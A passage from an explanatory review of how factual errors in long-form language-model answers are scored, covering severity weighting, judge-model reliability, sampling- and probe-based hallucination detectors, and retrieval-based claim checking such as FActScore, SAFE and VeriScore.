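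A metric that has a correct answer to compare against can divide by the total weight of the points in that answer. In *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks a reference answer into points and weights each one 3, 2 or 1 by importance. One of the paper's two scores adds the weights of the points that an answer contradicts and divides by the total weight. Contradicting one point of weight 3 gives a penalty of 3/6 = 0.50 if the reference has three points with weights of 3, 2 and 1, but 3/20 = 0.15 if it has ten points with a total weight of 20.

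This makes questions with short and long reference answers comparable, and padding an answer doesn't improve its score, because the formula doesn't include the answer's length. But the formula only covers contradictions of the listed points. If the reference answer on nuclear weapons doesn't discuss how common uranium is, the false claim that it is rare doesn't affect the score. A reference-free metric can catch such a claim, but it has no list of expected points to divide by. Yu and colleagues suggest having a strong model write the reference answer where none exists, though any mistakes in that answer would affect the scores.

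For many purposes, it would be better to report the penalties separately than to combine them. "One error of 5" and "six errors of 1" are short enough to report, and doing so lets readers with different needs, such as a doctor and a quiz-setter, draw their own conclusions from the same list.

### People and models weigh the same errors differently

The examples so far have assumed that the individual severities are right. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models judge the severity of very simple errors. They wrote a correct one-sentence description in Chinese for each of nine photographs, one of them for practice. They then changed a single Chinese character to create an error in the person's gender or age, or the colour or type of their clothing. For example, a man in a yellow top playing tennis became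 a woman, a boy, a man in a purple top or a man in a yellow overcoat.

Twenty-five university students rated the quality of the faulty descriptions from 0 to 100, without being told that they contained errors. For half of their ratings they saw the photograph, and for the other half they saw the correct description instead. GPT-4o and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, rated the same material. Two DeepSeek models that can't process images did only the text version. A lower rating means a more severe error. The averages below follow from the estimates in the paper:

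| Error | People, with photo | People, with correct text | GPT-4o, with photo | GPT-4o, with correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 26 | 37 | 70 |
| Colour | 33 | 38 | 48 | 79 |
| Age | 53 | 51 | 46 | 78 |
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 | 59 | 87 |

People rated the colour errors 20 points below the age errors when they saw the photograph and 12 points below when they read the correct text. GPT-4o rated the two about the same, with the colour errors 1 or 2 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Both DeepSeek models showed the same pattern. Doubao was the only model that essentially matched the order of the human ratings, but most of the differences between its ratings were too small to be statistically reliable.

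Sun and colleagues suggest that the human brain processes colour in a special way that these models haven't learned, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation. People's ranking of the errors also varied between experiments. In an earlier experiment that Sun and colleagues set out to repeat, online participants judged colour errors to be the worst and gender errors second. Both groups of participants judged these two kinds of error to be worse than the others, but GPT-4o did not.

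The levels of the ratings differ even more than their order. GPT-4o rated the same errors 28 to 34 points higher when it had the correct text instead of the photograph, while the human averages moved by 6 points at most. One possible reason is the wording of the prompts. In the text version, the models were told to consider how close the two descriptions were in meaning, which is a question about falsity. A sentence with one changed character is close to the original by that measure. In the photo version, the models were asked only for an overall judgement of quality, as the students were. If so, a small change in the instructions moved the ratings by more than the difference between the mildest and the most severe kind of error.

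These were single sentences with one planted error each, and the text version stated the truth. Long answers are harder to judge, so there is little reason to expect models to weigh errors in them more as people do. The finding about colour probably doesn't carry over, since few questions depend on the colour of a shirt. But a good correlation can hide a consistent misjudgement. In the text version, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ones, which many researchers would consider good, even though the model misjudged one whole class of errors. A severity score for long answers could correlate equally well overall and still be consistently too lenient on, say, wrong quantities.

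### How reliable are severity scores for whole answers?

The answers in ERRORQUAKE are closer to long-form. Wang had 21 open models answer 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, finance and biology, with a limit of 500 tokens per answer. Two judge models scored each answer against a reference answer. If their scores were within a point of each other, the final score was their average. Otherwise, a third judge also scored the answer, and the final score was the median of the three. Three experts then independently scored 519 answers from 15 of the models, without knowing which model had written each answer or how the judges had scored it.

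Wang measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from disagreement between raters.

| | Human raters | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater's score | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Reliability of the averaged score | 0.85 (three raters) | 0.55 (two judges) |
| Share of overrated answers at 2.0 | 13.7% | 33.5% |

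Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.55 arises because averaging over more raters makes a score more reliable. The standard formula predicts about 0.64 with three judges instead of two. The human raters also benefited from the choice of answers. Wang selected the 519 answers to cover the whole range of severity, and raters are more consistent when errors range from trivial to terrible than when most are similar. Still, one judge model's severity score is clearly less dependable than one expert's.

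The overrating figures of 33.5% for the judges and 13.7% for people are less comparable than they look. The 33.5% comes from a separate check in which one expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0. The expert thought 114 of them deserved no more than 0.5, 63 were debatable, and 163, less than half, were clearly moderate errors. Wang doesn't explain how the 13.7% was obtained, so the judges' figure is more informative.

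The judges did even worse on severe errors in a pilot study with 100 answers. They caught every answer that the human rater had scored 2.5 or higher, but the rater agreed with only 18% of the scores they gave in this range. The published rates imply that the rater found two such answers and the judges eleven. Two cases are too few to show that judges never miss a severe error, but nine false alarms among the other 98 answers are stronger evidence that they overrate severity.

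Yet the judges seem to do much better when the aim is to compare models. For each model, Wang calculated how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe, using a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*

Here *N* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, *a* reflects the overall number of errors, and *b* is the slope. With a slope of 1, errors become ten times rarer for each extra point of severity. With a slope of 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of them is severe. Human and judge scores ranked the 15 models by slope in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For individual answers, each rater's correlation with the judges was between 0.77 and 0.80.

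It makes sense that averages over many answers agree better than single scores, since the order of the models doesn't change if judges overrate every model's answers equally. But 0.89 is surprisingly high for so little data. There were only about 35 human-rated answers per model, and the paper's formula gives a slope of 1 a standard error of at least 0.18 with that few answers. The human slopes ran only from 0.72 to 1.27, so chance alone should have changed much of the order. The paper also has some inconsistencies, such as giving the number of judges as 8 in one place and 22 in another.

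A further check raises doubts about the slope itself. Wang merged the scale's nine levels into seven and then into five, and ranked the models again each time. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, while the target set in advance was above 0.85. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine levels. But in the pilot study, the human rater reliably distinguished only six of them, and both the rater and the judges seldom used most of the half steps. If the order of the models depends on such fine distinctions, it probably isn't a stable fact about the models.

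Wang's main example shows that the slope can mislead where a plain count of severe errors would not. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6% of their answers, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are more often catastrophic. According to the paper's table of expected errors, though, each would produce about 4,260 answers with a severity of 3 or more per million questions. At 3.5 or more, DeepSeek would produce 501 and Ministral 752. The slopes suggest the opposite because, as the full results show, Wang fitted them over different parts of the scale, starting from 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral.

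The study's list of reasons for overrating severity may be its most useful part for long-form answers. The judges penalised correct answers that came with many qualifications, used a different word from the reference ("emperor" instead of "king"), left out a minor detail or rounded a number. They also overrated severity more often in wordy answers. Long answers are full of qualifications, paraphrases and rounded numbers, so a judge that penalises these will tend to find more severe errors than there are. Some false alarms came from comparing the answer too literally with the reference. A reference-free metric can't make that mistake, but it also has no reference to show that the "emperor" is the right person.

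## Detecting errors from what models know, without looking anything up

Without a reference answer or a search engine, a metric can rely only on what a language model learned in training. Developers use that knowledge by asking models to point out errors, comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question, or training a detector to mark suspicious words. These methods find many errors, but they can miss one if the model behind the metric learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer.

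### Asking models to point out errors

A judge model can list errors without special training if its prompt asks for them. OpeNLGauge does this with several models at once, for one aspect of the text at a time. As Kartáč and colleagues describe it, the metric works in four steps:

1. Five open models read the task, the answer, any source text and a definition of the aspect. They are versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Command R+ and Mistral Large 2.
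2. Each model lists the errors it finds and grades the answer from 1 to 5.
3. A program averages the five grades to get the score.
4. A sixth model, Llama 3.3, merges the five lists and tidies up the format.

The sixth model, the "supervisor", mainly edits, so on an open question the metric relies on the five annotator models for factual knowledge. It helps if those models have different knowledge gaps.

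One rule works against this. Before the supervisor gets the lists, the program removes the list of any annotator whose grade is at least two standard deviations, and at least one full grade, from the average. With five annotators, a grade can be that far from the average only if the other four are identical. Suppose four models have wrongly learned that uranium is rare and grade the Reddit reply about nuclear weapons 5, while the fifth identifies the error and grades it 3. The average is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the fifth grade is exactly two standard deviations away. The program would discard the only correct error report, and the user would see a score slightly below the maximum without an explanation.

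Running six large models on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Kartáč and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate them. They collected texts from more than a hundred systems and had the large models annotate them, producing about 38,000 training examples, of which roughly 4,800 were answers to questions. For most tasks, they took four systems' outputs for each input and had the large models assess each output on three aspects, so that the small model would learn that a text can be good in one respect and bad in another. They converted the average grades to a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Training the small model, Llama 3.1 8B, took six hours on one graphics processor and used no human ratings.

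The seven test sets cover summaries, stories, descriptions of data, simplified text and dialogue. None contains long answers to open questions, so the tests show little about how well the models' own knowledge can replace evidence.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it when asked again, while a model that is guessing will often guess differently. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this into a metric. The model that wrote the answer writes *N* more answers to the same question, with more randomness in its choice of words. A judge model then reads each sentence of the original answer next to each new answer and decides whether the new answer supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

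*S* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

Suppose a model writes a two-sentence answer, saying first that uranium is a fairly rare element and then that a bomb needs enriched uranium. It then writes 20 more answers. Six support the sentence about rarity, 13 don't, and the judge gives no clear reply for one, which counts as half. That sentence therefore scores 13.5/20 = 0.675. Nineteen of the 20 support the sentence about enrichment, so it scores 1/20 = 0.05. The score for the whole answer is the average over its sentences, about 0.36.

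The judge should reply "no" if a new answer contradicts the claim or never mentions how common uranium is. A true but unusual detail can therefore look as suspicious as an invented one. The method also needs access to the writer, so it can't score the original Reddit reply this way.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly inaccurate. With ChatGPT as the judge, the metric's passage scores had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.78 using 20 extra passages for each original, and 0.76 using only four. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the judge instead compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article.

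Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the disagreement differently. They sort a model's answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. The semantic entropy is

*SE* = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

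where *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. In the simpler version, this is just the group's share of the answers. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If seven call uranium common and three call it rare, it is 0.61. With five different meanings in equal shares, it is 1.61.

The usual measure for such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On sentence-length answers from models such as Llama 2, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for having the model judge whether its own answer was true.

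### Applying repeated sampling to long answers

Even when a model is sure of the facts, its long answers can differ. One biography might begin with the person's family and another with their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a model split the answer into claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the entropy is calculated over these three answers and the claim itself. The claim's score is the average over its questions. With only four texts, the entropy for one question can take five values (0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39), so the measure is fairly coarse. Still, on 150 hand-labelled claims from biographies by GPT-4, it detected errors better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

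*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) later found that a simpler method worked better. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote biographies and answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model also wrote ten further answers to every prompt. The simpler method scores each claim in the original answer by the average probability that each further answer implies it. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the model and the topic, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for methods that turn each claim into a question.

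Bouchard and colleagues explain the gap using the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", for which a natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so even a well-informed model can give different correct answers, and this variation looks like doubt. Farquhar and colleagues split their biographies into larger units, which partly avoids the problem.

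An AUROC of 0.79 is useful for some purposes. Deleting the more doubtful half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. But for every 100 original claims, this removed about 27 true ones along with about 23 false ones. These figures also depend on labels that Gemini 2.5 Flash itself assigned by comparing each claim with a Wikipedia article.

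### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception.

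The uranium claim could easily be such an error. If 19 of the 20 extra answers also call uranium rare, the claim's SelfCheckGPT score would be 0.05 instead of 0.675, the same as the true claim about enrichment. Drawing more samples would not help, because most of them would repeat the mistake.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using short science and trivia questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and had the same meaning. They then tested how well several methods could distinguish correct answers from these errors and from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four models and two question sets. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

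| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that every sample repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that did not vary between samples. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, because the samples for some correct answers do vary, which makes those answers look more suspicious than the errors. The decline of the other two methods is more informative, because neither measures variation between samples.

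Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much stronger models.

Long answers add another problem, because a model can stay consistent with something it has just made up. If it invents a university for a scientist and then describes what she studied there, it may assign the description a high probability because it follows naturally from the invented detail.

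In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run. There were almost four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones. In the largest model, a claim was 1.7 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was. A sampling method may therefore flag the first unsupported claim in a run and miss most of the rest.

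### Training detectors to mark tokens

A detector can read an answer once and give each token a probability of being part of an error, without writing explanations or generating more answers. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained such detectors on solutions to maths problems.

They started with solutions by GPT-4o mini and had four other models mark incorrect passages, several times each. A model that marks a token in three of four attempts gives it a score of 0.75. The training target is a weighted average of the four models' scores, with larger weights for models that agree better with GPT-5 and o3 on a separate set of solutions.

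Since most tokens are correct, a detector could do well in training by rarely flagging errors. Min and colleagues prevent this by giving wrong tokens more weight. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are wrong, each wrong token gets a weight of 0.95 and each correct token gets 0.05.

They trained four sizes of Qwen3. On flawed solutions from a standard set of maths problems, their F1 scores for individual tokens were as follows:

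| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 4 billion | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 8 billion | 0.49 | 0.65 |

Even the smallest detector beat three of the four models that had labelled its training data; only o4-mini, at 0.71, did better. GPT-5 scored 0.87, but the test treated the average of GPT-5's and o3's labels as correct, so this score is a poor measure of GPT-5's accuracy. The smallest detector wrongly marked about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with about 1% for the largest.

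Detector size hardly affected the F1 after training, probably because a maths solution contains most of what a reader needs to check it. A detector can learn to notice when a step doesn't follow from the one before, but that skill doesn't help it check facts such as how common uranium is. The results therefore support using small detectors to find contradictions and faulty calculations in long answers, but not false facts. Min and colleagues chose reasoning errors partly because they think search tools can largely deal with factual ones.

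### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. Activations contain information that may not show up in the words the model writes. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find false names, dates, citations and similar details. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail in thousands of long answers. Any detail it couldn't confirm counted as false. Like TIGERScore, the finished detector works without evidence, but labelling its training examples required evidence.

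They also tried a stronger version that adds small trainable parts to the model's own layers. The table shows results for answers by Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | AUROC, general questions | AUROC, medical questions | False details caught, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with added parts | 0.90 | 0.91 | 72% |

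The last column applies when the detector wrongly flags 10% of the correct details. If an answer has 100 details and 20 are false, the best probe would flag about 14 of the false ones and 8 of the correct ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. The labels also contain errors. In a check with planted mistakes, the labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

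The uranium claim shows another limit. It contains no invented name or date, and the error lies in how it connects "uranium", a real element, with "rare", an ordinary word. The labelling method sometimes marked whole phrases in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues describe errors of this type as the main gap in their approach.

A probe's training target also affects which errors it detects. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that predict semantic entropy from activations, which removes the need for repeated sampling. An error that the model always repeats has low semantic entropy, so a probe trained on this target learns not to flag it. Training on labels from a web search avoids this problem.

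Other detectors use a model's internal activity to test whether an answer follows a source text. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measure how closely the tokens of an answer connect to those of the prompt in the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token depends on earlier ones. Weak connections may indicate a hallucination when the prompt includes the facts. The method is of little use for open questions, which don't include them.

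### Can a metric catch an error that its own model believes?

Here, a model "believes" a claim if it keeps making the claim and accepts it when asked. An evidence-free metric built on a model can't catch a false claim that the model believes. If the model has learned that uranium is rare, the metric has the same information whether uranium is actually rare or common. It must therefore give the sentence "Uranium is a fairly rare element" the same score in both cases, and in one of them the score is wrong.

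Chakrabarti makes a related point mathematically. Let *p*ₘ be the probability that a model gives to a possible next token, *p*ₒ the probability that a stronger model gives to it, and *δ* = log *p*ₘ − log *p*ₒ. The average of *δ*² over the first model's choices splits into two parts:

E[*δ*²] = (E[*δ*])² + Var[*δ*]

The second part is the spread of the disagreement between the models. Computing it requires *p*ₒ, so a detector that reads only the first model's output probabilities can't do it. This shows that a model can't measure its disagreement with a stronger model, though that disagreement is not quite the same as its distance from the truth.

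The argument about the two worlds is valid, but it assumes that the model would be the same in both. Models learn from texts, which would differ between the worlds. Even if most writers thought uranium was rare, some geology textbooks would give the correct figures, and training on them could leave a trace in the model. The argument also applies only to metrics whose model has learned the same false claim. How much these limits matter in practice depends on whether checking is easier than writing, whether the judge model has learned more facts than the writer model, and whether activations contain signs of uncertainty that are missing from the text.

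Some errors are clearly easier to check, such as the 1577 date for "Stayin' Alive" or a faulty step in a proof. A judge can also consider each claim separately, whereas the writer may have made the claim only to fit something it had already made up. A judge has no such advantage with a plain fact, such as how common uranium is. In tests by Tan and colleagues, asking a model about its own repeated errors usually worked better than chance, but with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, the method misses many of them.

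A judge with different knowledge is more promising. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them, though it may have made other mistakes or been inconsistent on the rest. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on that model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a probe on Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.88, and even using the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B instead raised it to 0.85.

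Obeso and colleagues found a similar pattern in long answers. Their probes worked almost as well on text written by other models, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Probes on larger models detected errors better, and text written by smaller models was easier to check. One likely reason is that a small model can't confirm some of the true facts that a larger one writes.

The benefit shrinks if models make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of false claims. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 5% if the second judge misses half of what the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so for accurate models and for models from the same developer. This is compatible with the 9.6% figure, because the paper's main measure of correlation covers only questions that both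 models get wrong. The finding suggests choosing a judge from a different developer than the writer's. It also means that agreement among several strong judges is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

Newer judges also have this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that grade texts against written criteria and found correlated errors across different developers and two types of judge, including the developers' more expensive models. These errors may come from shared beliefs learned in training, but the judges may also have read the criteria too literally or avoided giving top marks. The study therefore shows that judges' errors can be correlated, but not how often judges share a false belief about the world. The maths tests by Min and colleagues can't show that for GPT-5 either, because GPT-5 helped to write the correct labels.

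Activations provide the best evidence against a strict version of the argument. Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 even when all 16 of a model's answers agreed on the same falsehood, so the activations contained information about the error that the answers didn't. That information may not have been doubt about the particular claim, because a probe could learn which kinds of question the model often gets wrong and rate all answers to them as likely to be wrong. The AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the probes were trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, which fits this explanation at least in part.

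Those results are for short answers, where each reply is simply right or wrong. Obeso and colleagues tested long answers but didn't report separate results for errors that the model would repeat every time. Their AUROC of 0.90 could come mostly from detecting details that the model had guessed. Asking the model about each false detail several times, then scoring the probe only on the errors the model always repeats, would show how well the probe detects false beliefs.

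## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

A metric that retrieves evidence can catch an error that its own model would otherwise mark as correct, as long as it finds the right page. Most such metrics for long-form answers follow two early examples, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), in checking an answer claim by claim and reporting the share of claims that the evidence supports.

### From an answer to a score

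The full procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. A program searches for evidence, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web.
4. A judge model reads each claim with its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. The program divides the number of supported claims, *S*, by the total number of claims, *T*.

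Factual precision is *P* = *S*/*T*, where *S* is the number of claims in an answer that the retrieved evidence supports and *T* is the total number of claims. Splitting the answer into claims helps because a sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Suppose a variant of the Reddit reply about nuclear weapons reads: "The main problem is the fuel. Uranium is a fairly rare element, and a bomb needs a lot of one isotope, uranium-235. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enriching it takes thousands of centrifuges." A metric might process it like this:

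| Claim after rewriting | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is obtaining the fuel. | Confirms it | Supported |
| Uranium is a fairly rare element. | Describes uranium as common | Unsupported |
| A uranium bomb needs a lot of uranium-235. | Confirms it | Supported |
| Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. | Confirms it | Supported |
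| Enriching uranium for a bomb takes thousands of centrifuges. | Mentions centrifuges but no number | Unsupported |

The score is 3/5 = 0.60. The rewriting matters most for the fourth claim, because a search for "It makes up about 0.7%" would find nothing useful. The two unsupported claims lower the score equally, although the one about rarity is false and the one about centrifuges is true.

### FActScore and SAFE against human labels

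Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, write biographies of 183 people. Freelance annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. A tenth of the biographies had two annotators, who agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

The researchers next replaced the annotators with judge models that read passages from Wikipedia. One judge was ChatGPT. Another combined a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a second test, which hides each word of a fact in turn and estimates how likely that word is given the source. It accepted a fact only if both tests did. The table shows the percentage of facts that each judge accepted:

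| Writer | People | Llama with second test | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 61.6 | 72.3 |

Both judges ranked the three systems correctly. The paper's headline error of less than 2% holds only if the user picks the best judge for each system, which requires human labels. An average can also be right when individual verdicts are wrong, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. ChatGPT was the better judge of single facts, but its averages were too high because most of its mistakes were false acceptances.

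SAFE, from Google DeepMind, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim, checks whether the claim is relevant to the question, and runs five searches before reaching a verdict. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, its verdicts matched those of crowd workers on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a re-judged sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It was also about 20 times cheaper than the human raters.

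If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts and the crowd workers on at least 21%, not counting facts on which they agreed but were both wrong. The DeepMind researchers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", not better than a professional fact-checker.

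Some of SAFE's wins over the human annotators may come from better evidence rather than better judgement. The test used FActScore's biographies, whose annotators had checked facts only against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, avoided this problem by giving three annotators full access to the web. The annotators labelled 786 facts from biographies, and the researchers compared the majority label with the verdicts of three metrics. One was their own, BAFE, which first checks a fact against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support it.

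| Metric | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it relies on a single page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, it rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because the article on Flaherty doesn't mention it. SAFE's additional searches often returned duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the extra text sometimes distracted the judge. The percentages are raw agreement, not corrected for chance.

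### VeriScore and its successors

Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable facts, but answers to open questions also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. FActScore and SAFE extract claims from all of this material. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives examples of claims SAFE extracted, such as "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about one museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

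The VeriScore metric extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state that reliable outside sources could confirm. It processes each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so the claims make sense on their own without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

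Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims against the search results that VeriScore retrieves. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Results can be inconclusive when none of them covers the whole claim. In a separate check, for example, VeriScore rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the period.

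The researchers also read the full web pages behind the search results for 15 of the claims that people had found inconclusive. The pages confirmed one claim. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the remaining 12 produced only weak evidence against one. VeriScore merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported", so the claims it marks as unsupported need checking and may be true.

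The procedure is slow and can be expensive. Running VeriScore with GPT-4 and GPT-4o cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, so Song and colleagues also trained free open models to do the work. Even with these, an answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims needs 37 model calls and 23 searches. *EAVer* (2026) counts eight model calls and five searches per relevant claim for SAFE, which would come to 184 calls and 115 searches for the same claims.

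For *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list an answer's claims and give a verdict on each in one pass. Their program runs a search for each sentence of the answer, then gives the model the answer and all the results. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speed-up over VeriScore, but its average times per answer, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply about 4.5.

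VeriFastScore's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's for single answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 models. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not with human judgement. The two metrics' claims differed more than the correlations suggest. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict and 18% with the opposite one, and missed 15%. A manual check of 401 claims found no invented ones, but 29% of the answers had claims missing.

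Some newer metrics save time by searching only when confidence is low. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact tests the model's confidence before searching. EAVer is a trained model that groups related claims, accepts or rejects a group directly if its confidence is high, and reuses earlier search results for the other groups. It needs 3.14 searches per answer, compared with 15.62 for VeriFastScore.

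This saving can let errors through. If the model has confidently learned the false claim that uranium is rare, it can approve the claim without searching, and the metric then fails in the same way as one that uses no evidence. *SAGE* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using an agent that reads what it finds and refines its next search. It reports substantial to perfect agreement with human judgements on several sets of questions.

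### How choices within the pipeline change the score

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods that are supposed to make models more factual. They then scored the results with VeriScore on biographies and on general fact-seeking instructions. The methods brought almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. Changes to the metric, by contrast, could move the scores a lot. The untrained model's biographies show how much:

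| How the metric counts a claim | Average factual precision |
|---|---|
| A web search supports it | 0.35 |
| A web search supports it and it is relevant to the question | 0.28 |
| The Wikipedia article on the person supports it | 0.14 |

Across all the models that wrote long answers, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the general instructions. Such a filter is needed because supported claims can be irrelevant to the question. When one model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, its answer contained a statement that it had no information about him and an explanation of what garden designers do. The answer included no facts about Suarez, but it scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure close to factual precision because nearly all its claims had support.

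However, relevance is hard to judge automatically. In a human check of the filter, only 55% of the claims it removed were irrelevant, so the true drops are probably smaller. Song and colleagues found a similar problem in SAFE's relevance check, where 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

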